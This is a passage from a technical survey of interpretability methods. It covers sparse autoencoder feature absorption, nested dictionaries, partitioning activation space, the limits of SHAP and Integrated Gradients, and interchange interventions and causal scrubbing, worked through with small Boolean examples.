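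In one dictionary, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short". Instead, a second feature that responds to variants of "short" was active. Its alignment with the probe's direction was about a fifth of the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

Setting this second feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction. The model was therefore using first-letter information from the feature for "short", which anyone monitoring only the "starts with S" feature would have missed.

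They then measured how often this happens, as a share of the words the probe classifies correctly. A word counts only if all the main features for its letter are inactive and one other feature, aligned with the probe, affects the answer much more than any other. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The measure probably understates the problem, since it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information or a main feature is only weakly active. It also stops working in later layers, where the model has already copied the letter information to another position in the text.

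Increasing the dictionary's size can thus improve reconstruction while making individual features less reliable. More generally, Kůr and colleagues cite SAEBench, a 2025 suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, as evidence that better scores on the usual proxy measures don't necessarily lead to better results on practical tests.

### Nested dictionaries

One response is to train dictionaries of several sizes together. In a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, the first features in the dictionary form a smaller dictionary that must reconstruct the activations without the other features. There can be several of these smaller dictionaries, nested inside one another, and the training loss adds up the reconstruction errors from every size.

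In the artificial example, nesting can make absorption increase the training loss. If the inner dictionary contains only the feature for property 0, its squared error on an input with both properties is 1 when that feature is active and 2 when it is not. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the squared error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59λ, and Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003. The argument does not apply if both features belong to the innermost dictionary, since that dictionary can reconstruct the activations perfectly with or without absorption.

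Nesting also restores the monotonicity theorem's guarantee, even for a reader limited to one feature, because the larger dictionary keeps every feature of the smaller one. This requires that adding features never changes whether an old one is active. That condition holds when each feature has its own fixed threshold, but it can fail in designs that keep only the k largest values, because a strongly active new feature can take an old one's place among the k.

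### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

When a dictionary has millions of features, researchers often have a language model label them. The model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, which is scored by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new texts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that these scores can be high even on random structure. They cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights.

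Features in a network with random weights can score highly because the network still turns different words into different activations. Even before training, a feature could be active only on the word "short", and its description would predict its activity very well. The score shows that people can describe a group of inputs, but not that the network treats the group differently in producing its output. For example, if a network stored c but never used it, a feature for c would have a perfect description, but adding it would not improve any prediction of the output.

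A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something learned in training, unless it clearly exceeds the score from an untrained copy of the same network. The score also doesn't measure how complete a dictionary is, because it applies to one feature at a time.

### Dividing activation space directly

Exemplar Partitioning, Rumbelow's method, divides activation space into regions without first learning features. It subtracts a fixed centre from each activation vector, scales the result to length 1, and compares vectors by the angle between them. The first vector becomes an exemplar. Each later vector joins the region of its nearest exemplar if the angle between them is small enough, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a full batch, usually 16,384 vectors, produces no new regions. Every activation then belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar,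 so the regions form a partition.

The distance threshold determines how many regions there are, but a smaller threshold does not always give a finer partition. Suppose the activations are points on a line and arrive in the order 0, 10, 6, 4. With a threshold of 5, the exemplars are 0 and 10, and the regions are {0, 4} and {6, 10}. With a threshold of 3, 6 also becomes an exemplar, and the regions are {0}, {10} and {4, 6}. There are more regions, but 4 and 6, which were in separate regions, now share one. The order of arrival can also change the regions, and Rumbelow found that regions with few or scattered members were the least likely to reappear under a different order.

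She tested the method on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts, using a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions. For each concept, she chose the region that best separated 72 texts containing the concept from 72 without it, and tested this region on new texts. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranking depends on how close a text's tokens come to the region's representative, which is either the average of the region's members or its exemplar.

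| Regions | Score using region averages | Score using exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

More regions did not always help. This result is weak evidence about the partitions, since the test measures distance to one representative, not which region a token belongs to. Having more regions also means choosing among more candidates using the same 144 texts, which makes it more likely that the chosen one fits those texts only by chance.

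The best score is higher than the 0.911 that the same selection procedure achieves with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features, although Rumbelow used about a thousandth as many tokens to build the regions. A probe trained on labelled activations scores 0.946. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, but the feature originally paired with each concept scores 0.755. The feature whose description supplied a concept was often not the one that detected it best.

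Coarse partitions were enough for a more specialised task, finding a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at without saying. Rumbelow examined 21 such models, all trained by other researchers. She built between 42 and 121 regions for each and looked for regions that the trained model reached but the original model did not. For 17 models, the secret was among the four vocabulary words closest to the average of one of these regions. A model could have several such regions, so this count relies on knowing the secret. The count fell to 13 when she considered only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained model.

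In a smaller experiment, Rumbelow used prompts such as "40 (blue) red", with three colours in all six ordered pairs. A coarse partition had one region for each final colour, and a finer one had a region for each pair. Neither partition had a region for the colour in brackets alone. A reader can recover that colour only by combining two of the six regions, as with the "blue square" features.

### Separating the effects of partition and readout

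Researchers can test whether a failure comes from the partition or the readout by keeping the dictionary fixed and letting the readout use more features. If predictions improve, the dictionary's features already contained the information, and the readout was limited to too few of them. Chanin and colleagues did this for the letter L, which one dictionary split between a feature for capital L and one for lower-case l. A probe limited to one feature did noticeably worse than a probe allowed two.

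Rumbelow's tests on text classification show a larger effect. She described each text by the share of its tokens in each region and trained linear classifiers to predict labels such as topic or sentiment, with these average accuracies:

| What the classifier uses | One coordinate | All coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 203 regions | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 5,129 regions | 0.66 | about 0.85 |
| Original activations | 0.65 | 0.96 |

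A partition with 25 times more regions improves a classifier that uses one region by about 2 points and one that uses all of them by about 7. A reader who looks at one region at a time therefore misses most of the benefit of the finer partition. The remaining gap between 0.85 and 0.96 cannot come from looking at one region at a time. It could come from regions that merge texts with different labels, or from the limits of linear classifiers.

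By this test, split features and "blue square" features are failures of a limited readout. So is absorption, at least in the artificial example, where the partition is unchanged, and for "short", where another feature contains the missing information. Nesting clearly fails only in the constructed examples, where features a and c replace "a differs from b" and where a smaller threshold merges the points 4 and 6. Either a limited readout or a failure of nesting could explain the missing boroughs and the uneven AxBench scores.

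These experiments therefore do not show how often a larger dictionary for a real language model merges inputs that a smaller one separates. Stitching comes closest, but it compares decoder directions and reconstruction errors instead of cells. A more direct test would use all the larger dictionary's features together to predict when each feature of the smaller one is active. Accurate predictions on new texts would show that the larger dictionary had kept the distinction, but inaccurate ones could mean either that it had lost the distinction or that the predictor was too simple or had too few training examples.

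## Which models feature attribution can tell apart

Sparse autoencoders describe a network through features of its activations, whereas feature attribution scores each feature of its input. Each score is meant to show how much that feature contributed to one prediction. People use the scores to judge what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would get a loan approved.

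For a fixed input, an attribution method maps each model to a list of scores, so it cannot distinguish between models with the same scores.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, treats the features as players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the explained input and the rest take random values from a baseline distribution, usually the training data. With n features, the score of feature i is

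φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. This is the average change in v when i joins, if the features join one at a time in random order.

This is the marginal version of SHAP, which draws the random values whether or not they fit the values it keeps. The most common software packages use it, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). A conditional version draws only values that are plausible alongside the ones it keeps.

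Take two fair, independent bits and two models:

| Input | "a differs from b" | 1 − (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

Both models output 0 on the input 11. The first model's average output is 1/2. Fixing one bit at 1 leaves the average at 1/2, and then fixing the other bit at 1 lowers it to 0. A bit's score is its average effect over the two orders in which the bits can be fixed, so each bit scores −1/4. In the second model, fixing a bit at 1 lowers the average by 1/4 in either order, so each bit again scores −1/4. But changing both bits to 0 leaves the first model's output at 0 and raises the second model's output to 1.

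If the input bits are fair and independent, then for any model and any input, some additive model has the same output and Shapley values at that input. This additive model starts from the original model's average output, adds each bit's Shapley value when the bit matches its value in the explained input, and subtracts it otherwise.

Many other models also match the output on 11 and the two scores, because these give only three equations for four unknown outputs and leave one free number, t. The matching models output 2t on 00, 1 − t on 01 and 10, and 0 on 11. The score for *a* is −1/4 in all of them, but changing *a* alone raises the output to 1 if t is 0, leaves it at 0 if t is 1, and lowers it to −1 if t is 2.

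Knowing which outputs the model can produce therefore narrows down the models that match. If its outputs lie between 0 and 1, t is between 0 and 1/2, so changing one bit must raise the output by at least 1/2. If its outputs can only be 0 or 1, the only match is "a differs from b".

Yes-or-no models on three bits are nearly as easy to identify. At the input 111, M has Shapley values of 1/24 for a, 1/24 for b and 7/24 for c, and no other yes-or-no model has the same output and scores. In total, 248 of the 256 models can be identified from their output and scores at 111. The other eight form four pairs with matching outputs and scores. One pair is "an odd number of bits are 1" and the majority vote, which both output 1 on 111, with a Shapley value of 1/6 for every bit. If one bit is changed, the first model outputs 0 and the second still outputs 1. If two bits are changed, the first outputs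 1 and the second outputs 0.

If outputs are not restricted to yes or no, the output and n scores give n + 1 equations for 2ⁿ unknown outputs. For ten bits, that is 11 equations for 1,024 unknowns.

### Integrated Gradients and the two axioms

Integrated Gradients needs a model with slopes. It follows a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the explained input x and adds up each feature's effect on the way:

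IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

A model that outputs 1 when bits *a* and *b* differ, and 0 otherwise, can be written as a + b − 2ab. Its slope in *a* is 1 − 2b, which falls from 1 to −1 along the straight line from 00 to 11 and averages 0. By symmetry, the slope in *b* also averages 0, so integrated gradients gives both bits a score of 0. A model that always outputs 0 gets the same scores, although changing either bit of 11 changes the first model's output.

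The additive model scores −1/2 and −1/2 with this baseline, so Integrated Gradients distinguishes the two models, which Shapley values did not. If we instead average over all four inputs as baselines, both models again score −1/4 and −1/4, so the choice of baseline determines which models look alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to unstated choices of this kind, and argues that the failures occur when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

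Researchers often defend both methods by appeal to axioms, and two of these matter here:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output on x minus its average output over the baseline. (This is unrelated to the completeness of a set of concepts.)
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the score its own function would get alone.

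Completeness and linearity together fix the scores of every additive model. If feature i contributes fᵢ(xᵢ), its score must be fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the baseline. All methods that satisfy both axioms therefore agree on additive models, even if they disagree on others. Marginal SHAP always satisfies both. Integrated Gradients is always linear, but it is complete only if the model is smooth enough, for example if its slopes are continuous.

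### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether attribution scores can reveal how a model responds to changes in a feature. They treat this as a hypothesis test between two possible behaviours, such as the model's output rising or falling, when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. A test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the first behaviour.

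Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first behaviour when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all models in the class that show the behaviour in question. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability gets a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any test based on its scores,

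specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The result requires the baseline to sometimes give feature j a value outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can do this because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

The proof constructs a second model that has the same attribution score but behaves differently. Suppose there is one feature, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with a current value of 0.3, and the user asks about values from 0.1 to 0.5. The model f(z) = z outputs 0.3 at the current value and averages 0.5 over the distribution, so completeness gives a score of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second model outputs 0.6 − z up to z = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 2.2. It has the same output at the current value and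 the same average, so it gets the same score, but it decreases throughout the range the user asked about, while f increases.

Adjusting the model's slope outside the range can produce any score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that every score is compatible with every local behaviour, and they extend this construction to groups of features. So two rival models can have the same scores, in which case the test rejects with the same probability r for both, and its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r.

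The bound still holds when the models' steepness is limited, but it concerns only the worst case, so some scores can still rule out one direction. If no slope in the example can exceed 1 in size, a one-feature model whose output falls as its input rises from 0.1 to 0.5 can't score below −0.17, so a score of −0.2 rules out a fall. A score of 0 is still consistent with either rising or falling, which is enough for the bound to hold.

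### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers marginal SHAP, and it covers Integrated Gradients whenever that method is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove it for conditional SHAP, though they expect a similar result. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over nearby inputs) or LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs at nearby inputs).

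Two practical tasks are special cases. In recourse, the user asks whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In spurious feature detection, the user asks whether the output depends at all on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For both tasks, the theorem limits what the user can infer from the scores for one input without knowing more about the model. *Verified SHAP* (2026) derives provable bounds on a network's exact Shapley values, but even exact values would not rule out the rival models.

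The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average over models of the form axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. They claim that at x = 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time whenever the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. Their proof also assumes that the baseline average of x is 0, a condition they omit from the claim. With n = 2 and baseline averages of 0 for x and 3/4 for x², the signs disagree about 31% of the time. With the same n but a single baseline input of 0.8, they disagree about 2% of the time.

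Their positive result for gradients needs a similar correction. They state that the gradient always reveals whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes, but in the proof, what counts as small depends on the model. No single distance works for all differentiable models, because a model can be flat at the explained input and change steeply a short distance away. The result does hold if the models share a limit on how fast their slopes can change.

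### The experiments

Trained networks might be more regular than the rival models in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, differing only in their random seeds, on each of five tabular and three image data sets. Average test accuracy was between 80% and 100%, except on one tabular data set, where the task was to predict a number.

For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. In the recourse test, the correct answer was whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. In the spurious feature test, a feature counted as influential if varying it changed the output more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried 40 cut-offs for the scores and plotted the true and false positive rates for each.

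SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on almost every combination of task and data set. On some tabular tasks, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, though they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to guessing. The paper shows these results only as curves, with no number summarizing how close to guessing the methods were.

The tabular results are stronger evidence than the image results that the theorem matters in practice. In the image experiment, each feature was a single pixel, and the SHAP software approximated the scores by blocking out groups of pixels. People usually read such scores as a map of important regions, and the experiment did not test that use.

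### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has defined a question about model behaviour, the user can often still answer it by running the model on changed inputs. In the two-bit example, one query at 00 is enough to tell the two models apart.

The number of times the user must run the model depends on how many features change together. Suppose a model outputs 0 on the current input, and the user wants to know whether raising ten features by up to 0.05 each can bring the output up to 0.01. Suppose also that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. If the output reaches 0.01 at some point, it is positive wherever all ten features are less than 0.01 from their values at that point, so the user can try random changes and look for a positive output.

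A cube of side 0.02 around the peak fills 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, of the search region. From this, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms. Their calculation assumes that the whole cube lies inside the region. If the peak is at a corner, only 1/1,024 of the cube is inside, and the number of random queries needed rises to about 22 million.

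A regular grid does far better. If we divide each feature's range into thirds and query all combinations of the midpoints, any point has a query within 0.0084 of it in every feature, so the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries always find the peak. For comparison, computing the SHAP scores in the tabular experiments took up to 50,000 model evaluations per input, from 500 sets of features and 100 baseline samples.

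Three queries are enough for one feature, but the grid needs about 3.5 billion for 20 features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features, however the queries are chosen. Direct queries are therefore practical for questions about a few features at a time, or for models known to have more structure.

### Whether an explanation narrows the class of models

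The impossibility theorem concerns specific questions about a model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all. Within the class of models that the user considers possible, they compare the models that give the observed output on the explained input with those that also fit the explanation. An explanation is non-trivial if the second group is smaller than the first, and informative if the second group has a lower Rademacher complexity than the first.

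Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. Each of n random inputs is labelled −1 or +1 by a coin toss, and each model is scored by its average of label times output. The complexity is the highest score in the set, averaged over many draws of inputs and labels. With n = 1, it is half the gap between the models' highest and lowest outputs on an input, averaged over inputs.

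In the two-bit example, let the class contain all models with outputs between 0 and 1. If the user knows only that the output on 11 is 0, the other three outputs can be anything in that range, and the complexity is 3/8. The Shapley values restrict the outputs on 01 and 10 to between 1/2 and 1, which lowers the complexity to 1/4. They are therefore informative, even though they don't limit the output when both bits change.

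An explanation can be non-trivial without being informative. For example, a decision tree over real-valued inputs has a gradient of 0 everywhere except at its boundaries. A gradient of 0 rules out the trees with a boundary exactly at the explained input, but the remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set of trees does.

Günther and colleagues apply the test to four kinds of explanation, including anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule describing a box around the original input, plus the share of inputs in the box that get the same class as the original. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different class from the original.

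| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | linear functions; functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
| Marginal SHAP | trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
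| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The classes in the table all have bounded outputs or coefficients, and the results for limited depth need a large enough n.

The negative results rely on changing a model in parts of the input space where random inputs are unlikely to reveal the change. For gradients, it is enough to change the model in a tiny neighbourhood of the input x being explained. SHAP values at x depend on more of the input space, but only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one coordinate with x. When the features are continuous, a random sample almost never includes such an input. A deep tree can therefore fit the sample with tiny leaves and use its outputs elsewhere to produce the required Shapley values.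 A shallow tree has too few leaves to do both.

SHAP is exact for additive models, so the result for sums of one-feature trees is surprising. Each score is the feature's true contribution minus its average contribution. But the score describes the contribution only at the feature's current value, and a deep tree can give a different contribution at each of the other values.

When features are correlated, two models that agree on every real input can also get different marginal SHAP scores. For example, if two features are always equal, all real inputs lie on a diagonal. Marginal SHAP mixes values from different inputs, so it evaluates the model off the diagonal too. Changing the model there can change the scores without affecting its output on any real input.

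Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals avoid these problems because they guarantee the model's class over a whole region. An anchor without exceptions describes a set of inputs that all get one class, just as a cell does when its features suffice for a prediction. But practical software rarely finds the nearest counterfactual and usually searches for some nearby input with a different class, which falls under "any counterfactual" in the table.

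The other way to make explanations informative again is to restrict the class of models or add a guarantee to the explanation. Gradients are not informative for the class of all differentiable functions with limited slopes, but they become informative if the provider also guarantees that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing high-risk systems unless the developer can vouch that the model is simple or the explanation is stable.

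The test does not measure how much an explanation reveals. Gradients pass it whenever there is a finite limit on how fast the model's slopes can change, even if that limit is so loose that the gradient is almost useless. The test also applies to only one explanation at a time. Explanations that are uninformative separately can be informative together, since two facts can jointly settle a question that neither helps with alone. Günther and colleagues say that several uninformative explanations remain uninformative together, which is true for their constructions, where a model can be adjusted around many inputs at once, but not in general. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors who pool many decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent, and prove upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes.

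### Guarantees and retrained models

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) design explanations to come with a guarantee. They code yes-or-no features as −1 and +1 and look for a weighted sum of at most k features that equals the model's output on the explained input. The relevance error is the average penalty for assuming that every input with the same weighted sum as the explained input also gets the same output. If outputs are also coded as −1 and +1, this error is the share of those inputs that get a different output.

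Minimising this error exactly is infeasible for neural networks in general, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error, the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output, divided by four. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error,

where σ sets how closely the test inputs cluster around the explained one. For four features, the factor is 16 when all inputs are equally likely and about 1.2 when σ is 3. The method needs only the model's outputs, like the direct queries above.

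A low relevance error can still apply to very few inputs. For the function "a differs from b" at the input 11, equal weights on both bits give a relevance error of 0 because no other input has the same weighted sum. The guarantee then covers only 11, whose output the user already knew.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study how feature rankings change when a model is retrained. If two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely mainly on either one, so a ranking that reflects each model and orders every pair of features must change from one model to another. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% showed unstable rankings. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

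Their paper wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP satisfies both. The earlier theorem also concerns models that behave differently but receive the same scores, whereas retraining produces different models, and therefore different scores, even when the models' predictions on real data are nearly the same.

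## Testing a claimed partition by swapping activations

Researchers can test claims about cells directly by changing the activations inside a network. Suppose someone claims that one component, such as a layer or a group of neurons, carries only the feature "a differs from b". Then the component's activations on any two inputs in the same cell of that feature, such as 000 and 110, should be interchangeable. If we run the network on 000 but give the component the activation it has on 110, the output should stay the same. If the output changes, the component carries something else that the rest of the network uses.

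### Swapping inputs in M

The simplest version of the test treats the whole of M as one component. If M depends only on whether a differs from b, swapping an input for another in the same cell never changes the output. To test this, we draw one input at random, draw a second from the same cell (possibly the same input again), and compare M's outputs.

When a differs from b, M outputs 1 on all four inputs, so every swap preserves the output. The other cell contains 000, 001 and 110, with output 0, and 111, with output 1. Of the 16 ordered pairs in that cell, 10 (5/8) have matching outputs. The two cells are equally likely, so random swaps within a cell preserve the output 13/16 of the time. All six failing pairs combine 111 with one of the other three inputs, because the claimed partition does not separate 111 from them.

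This share equals Bassan and colleagues' score, 1 minus twice the within-cell squared error of 3/32, so a swap test measures that error without fitting a readout. The share is lower than the best readout's accuracy of 7/8 because the readout can always answer 0 when a equals b, while a swap sometimes brings in 111. A short test can also miss the problem, since ten random swaps all preserve the output about one time in eight.

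### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers test a component inside a network with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input but fix the component at the activation it has on a source input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory of explanation around this operation.

A network can compute M with two units. The difference unit is active when a differs from b, the all-ones unit is active only on 111, and the network outputs 1 when either is active. Replacing the difference unit's activation on the base input 000 with its activation on the source input 010 turns the unit on and changes the output from 0 to 1. The claim that the unit carries "a differs from b" predicts this change, because the two inputs are in different cells of the partition.

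Swaps between cells matter because a component with no effect on the output passes every test within a cell. Suppose the network also has a unit that stores "a differs from b" but feeds into nothing. A probe would find the feature there, and swaps within a cell would never change the output. Swaps between cells wouldn't change it either, which contradicts the claim that the network uses this unit.

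In causal abstraction, the explanation is a small program, called the high-level model, with its own variables. An alignment assigns a group of the network's variables to each high-level variable and maps the group's values to that variable's values. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment is a combination of ignoring some variables, grouping others, and merging values, which partitions the values into cells. They illustrate merging with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet belong in one cell because the bird pecks at both.

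The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and translating the result into high-level values always gives the same values as translating the intervention first and making it in the high-level model. The values must match for the intermediate variables as well as the output.

Few explanations of real networks meet this standard exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the high-level model give the same output after matching interventions. Suppose the high-level model outputs 1 exactly when a differs from b, and we align that variable with the difference unit. The outputs disagree only when the base is 111 and the source has a equal to b, which happens 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16 of the time, so the accuracy is 15/16. If we align the variable with the spare unit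 instead, the accuracy falls to 1/2.

The explanation scores 15/16 on the swaps but predicts M correctly on only 7/8 of inputs without any intervention. The swap score is higher because half of the swaps switch the difference unit on, and the all-ones unit then makes no difference. The score therefore depends on the choice of pairs. Geiger and colleagues make this explicit by requiring a graded version of abstraction to specify a measure of similarity, a probability for each intervention, and a rule for summarising the results. If that rule takes the largest disagreement, one failure on 111 would give this explanation the worst possible score.

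A low score can also result from testing the wrong alignments. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to choose which alignments to test, and may miss structure in the network if they choose badly.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a complete explanation by making, at the same time, all the swaps that the explanation allows. The explanation is a graph of steps, each matched to a part of the network, and it treats the unmatched parts as unimportant.

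A matched part can take its activation from any input on which the corresponding step has the same value, while an unmatched part can take its activation from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output. The steps below apply it to the two-unit network and the claim that only the difference unit matters.

1. Draw a reference input from the data, such as 110.
2. List the parts that feed the output. Here the difference unit is matched and the all-ones unit is not.
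3. For the difference unit, draw an input that agrees with the reference on whether a differs from b, such as 001. If matched parts feed this unit, repeat the procedure for them with 001 as the new reference.
4. For the all-ones unit, draw any of the eight inputs. When several unmatched parts feed the same place, one draw serves them all.
5. Compute the output from these activations, score it against the reference input, and average over many repetitions.

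When a differs from b, scrubbing always preserves the output. When a equals b, the scrubbed network outputs 1 with probability 1/8, while M outputs 1 on a quarter of these inputs, so the two match 11/16 of the time. Overall, scrubbing preserves 27/32 of outputs, slightly more than the 13/16 from swapping whole inputs, although both test the same claim about M. The all-ones unit is active only when a equals b, and drawing its input independently breaks that correlation. Redwood Research acknowledges that breaking correlations this way can make an incomplete explanation look more accurate.

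The usual score compares average losses. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines it as

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss),

where the shuffled loss comes from pairing the network's outputs with the wrong inputs' labels. An explanation scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed network does no better than the shuffled one.

Many researchers test a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average, instead of swapping in its activation from another input. Redwood Research argues that this tests whether the network could run without the component, not whether the component carries relevant information. For example, training can produce a backup that takes over when a component outputs zero. Zeroing the component then changes little, and someone could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. An activation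 from another input is still a normal value for the component, but it gives the rest of the network the wrong information.

Resampling removes only information that varies across the data, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. One common test uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the replacement activations come from the same sentence with other names, the grammatical information stays in place. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, no two of which used the same procedure, and found that small changes in procedure can change a circuit's score considerably. They also note that the number of paths through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes full causal scrubbing impractical.

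### Scores on two small networks

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Their main claim was that three attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) supply what the network needs to make this judgement. Two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Further claims added details of how the heads compute these checks. The main claim scored 88% with the details for the first two heads, 84% with the details for the third, and 72% with both sets. More detail allows more swaps, and testing the full explanation mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

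The other test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "AB" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple account of how a two-layer model does this scored only 35%. Redwood Research raised the score to 86% by letting information take additional paths, such as ones that let the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Both results show that making a more specific claim can lower an explanation's score. If every step of an explanation distinguishes all inputs, no activation can be swapped for one from a different input, so the explanation scores 100%. Causal scrubbing can therefore reveal when an explanation treats inputs as equivalent but the network does not, but it cannot reveal when the explanation makes distinctions that are absent from the network.

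Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later commented on the post that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy. One commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

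Researchers can rarely test every pair of inputs, so it would help to know from ordinary data which inputs probably share a cell. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, study this for images that influence a yes-or-no behaviour. Their observational partition groups images together if the behaviour is equally likely after each of them in recorded data, while their causal partition uses the likelihood of the behaviour when an experimenter chooses the image.

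The two can differ when a hidden factor affects both the image and the behaviour. In their example, one hidden coin toss decides whether the image contains a vertical bar, and another decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. The first toss and the horizontal bar both affect the behaviour directly, but the vertical bar has no effect. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.3 if the first coin lands heads, plus 0.4 if the image contains a horizontal bar.

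| Bars in the image | Probability in recorded data | Probability when an experimenter chooses the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The observational partition has four cells and the causal partition has two, each made up of whole observational cells. The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that the observational partition almost always refines the causal one in this way. When it does, images with the same probability of the behaviour in recorded data also have the same effect, so an experimenter needs to test only one image from each observational cell. Here, the experimenter can learn the effect of every possible image by showing four images, each often enough to estimate a probability, whereas there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels.

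"Almost always" means that the exceptions have Lebesgue measure zero in the space whose coordinates are the probabilities that define such a system. They fill no volume in that space, just as a line fills no area in a square. Two images with different effects can have the same observed probability only if these coordinates satisfy a particular polynomial equation, and the solutions of such an equation fill no volume unless every point in the space satisfies it.

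There are exceptions. If the first coin added 0.4 instead of 0.3, images with only a vertical bar and those with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5, but their effects would be 0.3 and 0.7. Almost any small change to the numbers would make the two observed probabilities differ.

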